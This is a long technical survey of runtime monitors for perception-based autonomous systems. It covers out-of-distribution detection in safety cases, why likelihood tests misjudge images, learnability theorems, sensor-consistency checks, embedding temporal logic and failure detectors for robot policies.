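If a detector has been tested only on daylight images and errs on 1% of them, its error rate at night is unknown, though it may also be low. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor can warn that the test result no longer applies, even when it cannot predict whether the detector's next output will be wrong.

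### Where the detectors serve in a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, reviewed where OOD detectors can support such an argument. They use the term broadly. For a car built for Europe, they would count all of these as OOD:

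- a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside the ODD;
- a European sign so rare that the training data hardly cover it;
- a sign that the network failed to learn because of the way engineers trained it.

Dario and colleagues would assign these to the ODD, OOD and OMS monitors respectively. In the review, detectors have a role at every stage of development:

| Stage | Use in the safety argument |
|---|---|
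| Specification | Engineers define the limits of the ODD and set measurable targets for the detector, such as a maximum rate of false alarms at a given detection rate. |
| Data collection | Detectors help to show that the data cover the ODD, contain nothing irrelevant and have correct labels. Generated images can fill gaps near the limits. |
| Training and verification | Detectors reveal where the network is uncertain or has learned too little. The engineers can then collect more data or narrow the ODD. |
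| Operation | Detectors report single anomalies, gradual shifts in the data and new kinds of scene, so that a person or a fallback system can respond. |

Hodge and colleagues criticise papers that treat "in distribution" as safe and "out of distribution" as unsafe. A robot that learned to avoid obstacles in buildings with white ceilings may work equally well in one with a black ceiling, but the safety case doesn't cover that building if it assumes white ceilings. A high detection rate doesn't make a system safe either, since a detector that works 99% of the time may fail in the one case that causes an accident. The effect of a missed input depends on the rest of the system, which most of the research leaves out.

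Some changes happen too slowly for a check on single images to detect. The crop in a farm robot's field looks much the same from day to day, but after two months it may look nothing like the training data. The review therefore calls for monitors that also compare data over longer periods. When a monitor detects a lasting shift, engineers have to revise the ODD and the safety case, and will probably have to retrain both the network and its detector.

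## Why high-dimensional inputs are hard to check

The warehouse cart's brake monitor compares one number, the measured deceleration, with another, the 2 m/s² that the design needs. A full high-definition colour camera delivers about 6.2 million numbers per image, and no single one of them tells the engineers anything about the scene. The argument that such inputs resist runtime checks has four premises:

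1. Engineers state assumptions about a few named quantities, and neither pixels nor learned features are such quantities.
2. Often only another perception model can supply the missing quantity, and it may fail together with the first.
3. Similarity to the training data is a misleading guide.
4. No detector works against every possible novelty.

### "The pedestrian is visible" as a condition on pixels

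Suppose a driving system relies on the assumption that any pedestrian ahead is visible in the camera image. An engineer checking this from the pixels might look for a patch of at least 500 pixels in the colours of skin or clothing. But clothes come in every colour, so a parked car would satisfy the rule. Looking for a tall, narrow shape excludes the car, but it accepts lamp posts and misses a crouching child. Comparing the image with stored pictures of pedestrians doesn't help much either, because the pixels can change a lot when the scene hardly changes. If a person in a striped shirt moves sideways by the width of one stripe, the shirt's light and dark pixels swap.

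A complete list of the images that show a pedestrian would be correct, but it would be too long to write, because even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take about 10^7398 different forms. Engineers use a neural network to detect pedestrians because nobody can write the rule. Dario and colleagues make a similar point about design domains, that people mostly turn to machine learning where they cannot fully specify the operating conditions.

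The values inside a network are fewer than its inputs, often a few hundred per layer, but no easier to use. An engineer could require value 217 to stay below 0.4, but nobody knows how this limit relates to pedestrians. Dario and colleagues call such rules opaque and uninformative about the safety of the whole system.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a "fundamental mismatch" between specifications, which engineers write in terms of positions, speeds and forces, and perception systems, which work with learned representations. Engineers usually bridge the two by adding a classifier or detector for each concept in the specification. Each one can be brittle or badly calibrated, and may work only in the setting it was built for. A new concept may also need a new module, since a program that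 recognises when a gripper is holding an object may not recognise when the gripper drops it.

Large pretrained encoders may already provide a usable vocabulary for describing images. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar scenes tend to get similar embeddings. Instead of checking a named quantity, Kapoor and colleagues check the distance between the current image's embedding and those of reference images. They acknowledge that this distance may not reflect the distinction engineers care about. For example, an image of a street with a pedestrian may be closer to an image of the same street without a pedestrian than to an image of a different street with one.

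Conditions on what an image shows are hard to check, though a program can directly compute properties like brightness or blur. Conditions on content can still be checked, but with less certainty. An accelerometer has a known measurement error, whereas a pedestrian detector's error rate applies only to images like those it was tested on.

### A second detector that misses the same objects

Engineers who doubt a sensor usually compare it with another source for the same quantity. Dario and colleagues note that this is difficult in computer vision, where there is "no straightforward alternative" to neural networks. The check on a pedestrian detector is therefore likely to be a second detector, as with the search drone.

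Suppose two sensors each miss 1% of objects. The table compares a case in which their misses are independent with one in which a fifth of each sensor's misses come from a cause that blinds both sensors. The one-fifth share is an assumption, chosen to show the effect of shared causes.

| | All misses independent | A fifth of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss because of the shared cause | 0 | 0.2% |
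| Both miss by coincidence | 1% × 1% = 0.01% | 0.8% × 0.8% ≈ 0.006% |
| Both miss | 0.01% | about 0.21% |

The shared cause makes joint misses about 21 times as common. It also makes the second sensor less useful as a monitor. That sensor misses 1% of all objects, but about 21% of the objects that the first sensor misses, which are the ones the system needs it to detect.

Halving both sensors' miss rates, with the same fraction of misses shared, only halves the joint miss rate, to about 0.10%. Cutting the shared fraction from a fifth to a fiftieth, with each sensor's miss rate unchanged, reduces the joint rate to about 0.03%. A third sensor hardly helps if the same cause makes it miss too.

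Familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap most when the monitor uses the features of the network it is checking. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on images of dogs. A monitor that measured how far a dog's features were from those of the training images had an area under the ROC curve of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network's training task did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats, so it had not learned any for the monitor to use.

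The best way to address this premise is to use a sensor that works differently from the camera. Lidar does not need daylight, so it still works when it is too dark for the camera. A system can also get some quantities without any perception. For example, a runway does not move, so an aircraft can compare the camera's result with a map and its satellite position. However, pedestrians are not on any map, and heavy rain can affect cameras and lidar at the same time.

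Engineers can also measure the overlap. In a test with 10,000 labelled objects, they should expect about one joint miss if the sensors are independent and about 21 in the shared case above. A test in dry weather will not reveal misses that rain causes. Nothing in principle forces two sensors to fail together, so engineers may be able to reduce the overlap, though doing so is hard.

### House numbers that seemed more familiar than the training images

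Engineers might check only whether an image resembles the training data, without naming any quantity. A generative model seems well suited to this. It learns to produce images like those it was trained on, and many such models can compute an image's likelihood, which is the probability density the model assigns to it. A monitor could then reject images with a low likelihood, as Bishop proposed in 1994.

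Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can go badly wrong. They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then had it score photographs of house numbers. They did the same with pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. The scores are in bits per dimension, and a lower score means a higher likelihood:

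| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.464 | House numbers: 2.389 |
| Clothing | 2.958 | Handwritten digits: 1.833 |

The house numbers were likelier than even the training photographs, which scored 3.386. A gap of about one bit per dimension adds up to over 3,000 bits for an image made of 3,072 numbers. Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result. Averaging five separately trained copies of Glow hardly changed it, which is another case of several models making the same error. Images of a single colour had the lowest score, 0.589, meaning they were rated the most likely.

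*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites a later test with the same two collections in which the likelihood's discriminability was 0.064, meaning that the house number had the higher likelihood in about 94% of pairs. Engineers can't fix this by reversing the threshold, because a model trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihoods to animals and vehicles.

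### Where the samples of a distribution lie

A simple distribution shows how a point can have a high density without being typical. Take 10,000 independent numbers, each from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their joint density at a point x is proportional to

exp(−‖x‖²/2),

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin, so the density is highest at the origin. But the squared distance of a random sample is the sum of 10,000 squares that average 1, so it is close to 10,000. The samples therefore lie about 100 from the origin, nearly all of them between 97 and 103. At the origin, where samples practically never fall, the density is about 10^2171 times as high as at distance 100.

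This happens because there is far more space at larger distances. Moving from distance 1 to distance 2 divides the density by about 4.5 but multiplies the amount of space at that distance by 2^9999, a number with over 3,000 digits.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) suggests that something similar happens with images. The region that contains almost all samples is called the typical set, and it need not include the points of highest density. For the paper's model of clothing images, an all-black image had the highest density of any input tested, yet the model never generated one. A camera with a covered lens would produce such an image, and a monitor that rejects only low-density inputs would accept it.

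### Competing explanations

A related explanation in the 2018 paper is that the house-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as the animal and vehicle images but vary less, so they lie nearer the middle of the distribution. If so, making an image greyer should raise its likelihood, and it did. Fog also reduces the contrast of a camera image, so a likelihood monitor might rate a foggy road as more familiar than a clear one.

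Kim and colleagues use a formula that shows when even a perfect model would rank the images wrongly. Let P be the distribution of the familiar images and Q that of the foreign ones. The average log likelihood of familiar images minus that of foreign images is

D(Q‖P) − [H(P) − H(Q)].

H is the entropy, a measure of how varied the data are, and D measures how much Q differs from P. Foreign images get the higher average likelihood whenever their entropy is lower by more than D.

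Suppose the foreign data have the same mean as the normal distribution above but half its standard deviation. Their average log density is higher by 0.375 per dimension. In one dimension, this shift is small compared with the usual variation between samples, but over 10,000 dimensions it adds up to 3,750, and the two sets of log densities practically never overlap.

Researchers disagree about how much the imperfections of real models matter. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) attributes the failures to models fitting the complicated distribution of images poorly. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a test based on typical sets worked well in the same settings, so the failures do not by themselves prove that the models are miscalibrated.

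*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) explains how a model can assign a high density to images unlike its training data and still never generate them. For example, a three-dimensional model could put 99% of its probability in a flat sheet 1 unit wide in two directions and 0.001 thick, and the other 1% in a needle 1 unit long and 0.001 thick in the other two directions. The needle has about a hundredth of the sheet's probability but only a thousandth of its volume, so the density at its centre is about ten times that at the centre of the sheet. Images of house numbers would correspond to the needle, since they vary in fewer ways than photographs of animals and vehicles. If the needle were even thinner and had a much smaller share of the probability, its density could still be high, but the model would practically never produce a sample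 there.

It is still not known why high-dimensional inputs are hard to check. *Resultant* (2024) calls the fundamental reasons unresolved, and *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still lists several possible ones: high density outside the typical set, models that respond to low-level features rather than content, and the higher likelihood of simple images.

### Remedies and their gaps

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues rejects a batch of inputs if the batch's average log likelihood is too far above or below the training data's average. It succeeded in several cases where a simple threshold had failed, but its results for the same pair of image datasets varied drastically between generative models.

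The normal distribution also shows what such a test can miss when it examines one input at a time. The test would correctly reject the origin, but it would accept a point at which all 10,000 numbers equal 1, because that point is exactly 100 from the origin. If the numbers were pixels, this point would be a uniform image, slightly brighter than average.

Other remedies adjust the likelihood for the image's complexity, measured for example by its compressed file size, or compare the likelihood with that under a model of the background. Kamkari and colleagues also estimate how many independent directions the model allows around the image, and reject images for which this number is too small. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises most of these methods for reducing the evidence to one or a few numbers. The typicality test also does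 this, which is why the uniform image passes it.

According to Li and colleagues, better density models would not solve the problem, because a monitor needs to know whether an input more likely comes from a different distribution. Up to a constant that reflects how common novel inputs are, the odds of novelty are

p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar),

and a generative model of the training data supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and novel ones a normal distribution around 2, both with standard deviation 1. A value of −3 has a low familiar density, so a threshold might reject it, but its novel density is about 3,000 times lower still. A value of 1.5 has a much higher familiar density, yet it is 2.7 times as likely under the novel distribution.

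Monitors based on classifiers have a similar problem. They often treat an uncertain classification as a sign of novelty, but a familiar image can be hard to classify because it shows two objects, and a classifier can assign an unfamiliar object to a known class with high confidence. Li and colleagues tested several such methods on 14 image classifiers. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the methods also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

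### Does low-dimensional structure help?

Real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so a monitor may only need to handle the few ways in which real scenes vary, rather than thousands of dimensions.

There is good evidence that images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values. Kim and colleagues estimated the number of independent ways images vary in four collections, and in each the estimates were at most 2% of the number of pixel values per image. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 pixel values, two methods gave estimates of 11 and 26. Such methods tend to give estimates that are too low when the true number is large, so the true numbers may be higher.

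Likelihood worked well on data with fewer dimensions. On 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns, a likelihood monitor had an average discriminability of 0.858, the best of 14 methods. It did worse than chance on only one dataset, which was also difficult for most of the other methods. This is encouraging for monitors that track low-dimensional data such as speeds, temperatures and motor currents.

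For images, low-dimensional structure is not enough. The researchers reduced each image to 30 roughly independent components. For a model trained on CIFAR-100, another collection of small photographs, discriminability against house numbers rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30, which is still worse than guessing. When they trained on house numbers and tested on the photographs, the same reduction lowered discriminability from 0.993 to 0.862. Low-dimensional structure can even be part of the problem. In Kamkari and colleagues' explanation, the needle has a high density because it has fewer dimensions than the sheet.

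The reply therefore works only if the monitor can find the directions that matter. The third premise holds for likelihood computed from pixels, but it does not rule out every measure of similarity.

### Novelties that the training data cannot reveal

Even a good measure of similarity needs a boundary between familiar and novel inputs, and the training data contain only familiar ones. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examine when a program can learn this boundary. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, can get as close as desired to the lowest error its set of possible detectors allows. It must do so at a guaranteed rate for every combination of familiar and novel distributions under consideration.

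Their first impossibility theorem allows all combinations of familiar and novel distributions, including those that overlap. Detection is then not learnable for any set of detectors in which at least two divide the inputs differently. Suppose an image is equally likely under the familiar and the novel distribution. The monitor should accept it if 1% of inputs in operation are novel and reject it if 99% are, but the training data are the same in both cases.

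A second theorem covers familiar and novel inputs that never overlap. Detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

- for every input, at least one of the possible detectors would reject it;
- there is no finite limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept;
- the set of detectors has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its members can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

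Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. This makes learning possible in ordinary classification, but it is not enough here.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves a stronger result with no limit on the set of detectors. Part of the argument uses detectors that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. Suppose the familiar inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the only novel input is one particular number that never occurs among them. A detector that rejects only this number makes no errors. But a million familiar examples rule out only a million candidates, and infinitely many remain. A detector can catch the novel number for certain only by rejecting every number not among the examples, which includes almost all future familiar inputs.

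### Restrictions that make detection possible

The obvious objection is that real novelties are not chosen to be undetectable. Garov and Chaudhuri therefore asked what engineers would need to know in advance:

| What the engineers know | Can a detector learn the boundary? |
|---|---|
| Familiar and novel inputs do not overlap | no |
| They are more than a known distance apart | yes |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one kind changes smoothly, within known limits | yes |
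| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex, with no dents or holes | no, in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the familiar inputs also have an ordinary probability density | yes, but no fixed number of examples is enough for all cases |

In the second and third rows, a fixed number of examples is enough if the engineers also know a limit on the size of the familiar region. Otherwise the number needed depends on the case.

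The method in the second row accepts any input within the known distance of a training example. The number of training examples it needs depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose covering the familiar region takes one example for each combination of high and low values across all dimensions. Ten dimensions then need 1,024 examples, and 100 need about 10^30. If images vary in only 26 independent ways, about 67 million examples are enough, so low-dimensional structure helps this method.

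Fang and colleagues show that when familiar and novel inputs don't overlap, detectors built from a standard type of neural network can learn to tell them apart if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the result is of little practical use because there are 10^7398 possible images even at 32 by 32 pixels. Their other positive results require a single detector that is close to the best possible against every novelty the engineers consider. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

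These restrictions are easiest to justify in a closed setting such as a warehouse. Hodge and colleagues note that at the highest level of driving automation, the design domain is the entire real world.

Another way around the theorem is to collect examples of novel inputs, but this helps only if future novel inputs resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like the known classes.

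### Only some changes matter

A monitor doesn't need to detect harmless changes, such as a black ceiling instead of a white one. Li and colleagues argue that for mild changes, such as noisy images, it is often better to make the network handle them than to raise an alarm. The two aims can conflict. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%.

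This reply usefully narrows the task. Engineers can label the network's errors on familiar images and train a monitor to recognise similar ones, which is an ordinary learning problem that the impossibility theorems do not cover. But they do not know whether an untested kind of change to the input, such as the black lines painted on the road, will cause errors.

### What large pretrained models add

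Images from across the internet probably include most things missing from the training data of a robot's own network. An encoder trained on those images may therefore have useful features for an object that is new to the robot, which helps with the first three premises.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows uneven gains. Kim and colleagues applied likelihood to embeddings from pretrained models instead of to raw images and texts, and this method did better than the other neural-network methods on nine of ten datasets. Its discriminability was 0.953 for CIFAR-10 but only 0.584 for house numbers, and it was no better than guessing for film reviews.

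Li and colleagues tested how well the features could, at best, separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They trained a linear classifier on the features using examples of both kinds of image, which a real monitor would not have. In a difficult test with unfamiliar classes of object, the classifier's area under the ROC curve was still more than 0.05 short of perfect, even with the largest version of the pretrained encoder DINOv2. The researchers call this gap irreducible, but a more flexible classifier or a newer encoder with better features might reduce it.

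Real monitors did worse than this classifier, partly because engineers cannot tell which features the monitors should use. In tests with four smaller networks, keeping only the most relevant features improved one standard method's discriminability by over 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, and engineers do not know in advance which set a system will encounter.

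### Limits of principle and limits of engineering

It is a theorem that familiar examples alone do not determine what is novel, so larger networks and more training data will not change this. Likelihood also does not measure familiarity, even in principle, because a perfect model of the training data can assign higher likelihood to simpler images from outside the training distribution.

The other difficulties are engineering problems. Nobody can write a formula for "pedestrian" in pixels, but detectors and encoders can approximate one, and engineers can measure their error rates. Sensors that work in different ways are less likely to fail under the same conditions. Better features let monitors detect more kinds of novelty, though the error rates in tests so far would be too high for a safety-critical system with no other protection.

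Given the theorem, engineers' only option is to specify which kinds of novelty the monitor has to detect. For the warehouse cart, they might assume that any unfamiliar obstacle reflects enough laser light to produce at least ten lidar points. A monitor could then detect obstacles that no training image contains. But this adds a new operating assumption, which a glass door could violate.

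## Checks designed for perception systems

Engineers can build monitors that check for particular signs of trouble, but not one that recognises every kind of unusual image. For example, two sensors may give conflicting readings of what is on the road, a camera image may start to resemble a known hazard, or a robot's control network may output contradictory movements. Engineers can also give the scene to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text, and ask whether anything is wrong.

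### Sensors that disagree

A consistency check compares two pieces of information that ought to agree. If a lidar-based detector reports three obstacles in some area and a camera-based detector reports two, at least one detector is wrong, whatever the obstacles look like. The check compares short lists of objects, so engineers do not have to write rules about pixels.

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, built such checks for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and tried them in a simulator. Apollo has separate obstacle detectors for lidar, camera and radar, and a sensor-fusion program that merges their lists into a fourth. Every 0.3 s, the monitor compares these four lists in all six possible pairs. For each pair, it runs three tests on the area that both sources cover:

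1. Number: the test fails if the two lists contain different numbers of obstacles, which means that one source has missed an obstacle or imagined one.
2. Position: the monitor matches the obstacles in one list with the nearest ones in the other. The test fails if any matched pair is 2.5 m or more apart.
3. Class: the test fails if two matched obstacles have different labels, such as "car" and "pedestrian".

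A failed test shows that something is wrong but not which list is at fault, so the monitor searches for the explanation that best fits all 18 results. Suppose the camera's list has one obstacle fewer than each of the other three lists, and three tests fail as a result. A single missed obstacle in the camera's list would explain all three failures, whereas the alternative requires simultaneous faults in the other three lists. The most accurate version also uses the frequency of each fault and the reliability of each test, estimated from 1,320 labelled examples, and takes less than 1 ms per check.

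In 165 new examples, this version correctly judged whether a possible fault was present 93.3% of the time. Most possible faults are absent at any given moment, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds. For faults in the obstacle lists, accuracy was 96.7%, but a program that never reported a fault would have scored about 93%. The monitor found 67% of the faults present, and 85% of the faults it reported were real.

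Combining the tests helps mainly to locate a fault. A simple alarm on any failed test was right about whether a fault existed 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the combined monitor, because the combined monitor sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm.

In a separate scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 s before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s and could have stopped in 1.4 s. The deer then left the radar's field of view, and the lidar and camera missed it, so the tests passed for a few metres. In ten more runs at different times of day and in different weather, the alarm came 7.54 s before the collision on average, with no false alarms.

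Antonante and colleagues also calculated how many simultaneous faults their tests could locate with certainty. The number is five if a test fails whenever either of its lists is wrong, three if it may pass when both lists are wrong, and zero if it may pass whenever anything is wrong. The lidar and camera both missing the deer is an example of the second case.

The detectors in this study date from 2022, so its percentages do not describe current ones. The limitation still applies, because comparing sensors cannot reveal an object that all of them miss.

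### Successive frames and physical limits

Engineers with only one sensor can compare its output with what it reported a moment earlier. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, wrote a tool that checks such rules on lists of detected objects. One of their rules concerns objects that vanish for a single frame, such as a car that the detector briefly loses:

for every object in the current frame, if its confidence is above 0.8 and it is away from the image's edges, then it was in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7.

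The condition about the edges allows cars to enter the picture. Tracking software gives each object a number, so that the monitor can tell whether two frames show the same car. Here is an invented run:

| Frame | Detector's confidence in the car | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.92 | no violation |
| 12 | not detected | no violation |
| 13 | 0.91 | violation, because the car was not in frame 12 |
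| 14 | 0.93 | no violation |

The monitor reports the gap only at frame 13, when the car is back, because the rule tests only objects in the current frame. If the detector never found the car again, the monitor would report no violation. Engineers could add the reverse rule, that every object in the previous frame must still be there, but it would raise a false alarm whenever a car drove behind a truck. The original rule also raises a false alarm when the car comes out again.

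Another rule requires each object's bounding box, the rectangle the detector draws around it, to overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30% of its area. A box that jumps across the image breaks this rule.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran both rules in a driving simulator with a cyclist on a dark road and a half-hidden pedestrian. They measured only computing time, not how many errors the rules caught. With ten objects in view, the rule about vanishing objects took about 0.5 ms per frame. The time grows exponentially with the number of objects a rule compares with each other, so engineers have to keep the rules simple. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) found similar growth for some rules about shapes, but only if the program ignores geometry when it stores the shapes.

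A third comparison is between the software's estimate and physical limits. Antonante and colleagues suggest testing whether a vehicle could have made the movement that its software computed from two successive lidar scans. If a car cannot exceed 50 m/s and scans ten times per second, it moves at most 5 m between scans, so an estimate of 8 m must be wrong.

Rules about consistency between frames and about physical limits need little preparation beyond an object detector, a tracker and sensible tolerances. They catch sudden errors, but they don't flag a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame.

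### Temporal logic over learned features

The checks so far apply to things that an existing program can detect and measure. There may be no detector for a condition such as "the gripper has not grasped the object". Kapoor and colleagues let engineers define such a condition with example images. Their embedding temporal logic works as follows:

1. Engineers choose one or more reference images that show the condition, and a pretrained encoder turns each into an embedding.
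2. While the robot works, the encoder does the same with each camera image.
3. The monitor computes the distance from the current embedding to the nearest reference embedding.
4. The condition counts as true if this distance is at most a threshold ε.
5. Words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" combine these conditions into statements about time.

One of the paper's formulas is

always (distance to the nearest "not grasped" image ≤ 0.409).

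The table follows it through four images:

| Time step | Distance | Margin (0.409 − distance) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.327 | 0.082 |
| 13 | 0.374 | 0.035 |
| 14 | 0.403 | 0.006 |
| 15 | 0.427 | −0.018 |

At step 15, the gripper is holding the object, the margin is negative, and the monitor reports a violation. The shrinking margin over the previous three steps could also serve as an early warning.

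Engineers set the threshold using recorded runs in which they know when the condition was true. They can pick the value that best balances the two kinds of error, or use conformal prediction. For the latter, they find the largest distance in each run at which the condition was still true, then choose a threshold high enough to cover every such distance in, say, 90% of new runs.

A high threshold is cautious only if the condition describes a hazard, because the monitor then rarely misses the hazard. In the formula above, the condition should always hold, so a higher threshold would make the monitor slower to report that the gripper has closed. Engineers who want to avoid missed alarms would do better to use reference images of a grasped object and require the robot's observations to stay dissimilar to them.

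In a simple simulated world, a small car had to avoid a zone. With the balanced threshold, the monitor recognised 94% of the moments when the car was in the zone, and 69% of its reports were correct. When the car had to reach two places in a given order, the monitor was right about every run.

Results for simulated robot arms varied more. The F1 score was 0.961 for picking up and placing an object, 0.897 for stacking blocks and 0.593 for sorting them. The average was 0.817, slightly better than the 0.790 for a monitor that measures how unusual an embedding is.

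The researchers also tested the monitor on recordings of a real robot doing five tasks. The average F1 score was 0.813, and the monitor got the order of the steps right in four tasks. In the fifth, the encoder gave images of different steps similar embeddings, which no threshold can separate. The researchers took the correct answers from the gripper's position sensor, so a threshold on that sensor's reading could have replaced the monitor. Testing the monitor on conditions that no sensor measures would be more useful.

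### One monitor for changing specifications

Operators may change a robot's safety rules from one mission to the next. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, designed monitors that can check a new rule without retraining. They trained a network to estimate named quantities from images.

The network estimates seven safety margins, such as the clearance ahead. A margin of zero or more means that the corresponding condition holds. Simple arithmetic then gives the margin for rules that combine these conditions. The margin for "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins, the margin for "A or B" is the larger, and the margin for "always A during the last four steps" is the smallest margin for A over that period.

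The estimated margins contain errors, so the monitor subtracts an allowance calculated using conformal prediction. If the result is at least zero, the monitor certifies the moment as safe. Otherwise, it reports "uncertain". With an allowance of 0.82, an estimated margin of 1.5 leaves 0.68, which is enough to certify the moment as safe, while a margin of 0.5 leaves −0.32, so the monitor reports "uncertain".

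The researchers compared two designs. The rolling monitor estimates the seven current margins and stores past estimates. The semantic-basis monitor directly estimates 70 summaries, such as "the smallest clearance ahead during the last 16 steps". On a simulated crossroad with pedestrians, the rolling monitor needed a smaller allowance for error on a rule about the last step (0.21 against 0.33). It needed a larger one on a rule about the last 16 steps (2.25 against 0.56), because it has to allow for the worst error at any of those steps.

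On recorded traffic from the company Waymo, both designs kept their promise that at least 90% of the stated lower limits would be correct. This promise covers all moments together, and most moments are safe. One of the safety conditions held 96% of the time. For this condition, the semantic-basis monitor would produce about the following counts in 1,000 moments:

| | Certified as safe | Uncertain |
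|---|---|---|
| Safe moments | 837 | 123 |
| Unsafe moments | 13 | 27 |

About 98.5% of the certificates are correct, but the monitor certifies almost a third of the unsafe moments. A stricter version, whose guarantee covers every moment of a run at once, issued no false certificates in the tests but certified only 52% of moments, compared with 85% for the original.

Training the network requires images labelled with the true positions of everything in them. Hoxha and colleagues trained it on 5,000 simulated runs and 50,000 traffic scenarios, and used further runs for calibration. A rule about a new quantity, such as whether a pedestrian is looking at the car, would require new labels and retraining. In embedding temporal logic, the same rule would need only new reference images and a new threshold.

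For the Waymo test, the researchers generated bird's-eye views of 64 by 64 pixels instead of using camera images. These views contain no rain, glare or hidden pedestrians. Estimating the same margins from real camera images is harder, and the researchers did not test this.

### Failure detectors for learned robot policies

In many newer robots, a single network called a policy turns camera images directly into movements. These robots have no separate map or planned path whose assumptions engineers could check. Vision-language-action models are policies of this kind. According to *SAFE* (2025), they succeed in 80% to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% of attempts at new ones.

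*SAFE* introduced a detector that reads the policy's internal values. The researchers let the policy attempt several tasks and labelled each run as a success or a failure, without marking when things went wrong. They trained a network with only one or two layers to compute a failure score from the values in the policy's last layer. They used successful runs to set the alarm threshold, which changes during a run.

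The main test used tasks that the detector had not seen in training. Its discriminability averaged 0.78 (between 0.73 and 0.85) over four combinations of policy and simulator, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. On a real robot arm, the researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures in each of 13 tasks, and the detector again did best. It raised alarms when the policy froze or an object slipped out of the gripper, and took less than 1 ms.

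Part of this success may simply reflect run length. The detector behind the 0.78 figure adds up its scores from the start of the run, and failed runs tend to last longer. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, found that another detector with cumulative scores detected failures mainly by their length, which makes its alarms late.

Römer and colleagues built a detector that looks for two signs of failure. It needs no data from failed runs and adds up scores only over a recent period.

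One check detects unfamiliar images by comparing the outputs of two networks, which both receive the policy's internal representation of each image. The first network has fixed random weights. The researchers train the second to reproduce the first's outputs on images from successful runs, so the outputs are close for familiar images and differ more for unfamiliar ones.

The other sign is indecision. The policy is partly random, so the detector can ask it for many proposed movements at once and measure how scattered they are. The standard deviation would be misleading here. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side:

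| Ten proposed paths | Standard deviation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| five pass 20 cm to the left of the obstacle's centre, five pass 20 cm to the right | 20 cm | 1 bit |
| spread evenly from 18 cm left to 18 cm right | 11.5 cm | 3.3 bits |

In the upper row, every proposal belongs to a clear plan. In the lower row, some lead straight into the obstacle, although the proposals have a smaller standard deviation. The detector therefore uses entropy, computed here by dividing the space into 4 cm intervals and measuring how evenly the proposals fill them.

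The researchers tested the detector on five tasks, including sorting blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. They used 50 successful runs to prepare it for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The results depend heavily on how engineers combine the two signs and set the thresholds:

| Alarm if | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| both signs are present | set separately for each time step | 91% | 35% |
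| both signs are present | band that covers whole successful runs | 72% | 16% |
| either sign is present | one constant value | 93% | 57% |
| either sign is present | set separately for each time step | 100% | 95% |

The detector catches 91% of failures but also raises many false alarms. If a policy failed in 10 of 100 runs, the detector would raise about nine correct alarms and 32 false ones.

The band has a proven limit on false alarms, which the researchers set between 1% and 10%, yet it flagged 16% of successes. A likely reason is that some tests used objects and starting positions that the researchers had deliberately changed, which the guarantee does not cover. The thresholds that produced the 91% result have no such guarantee.

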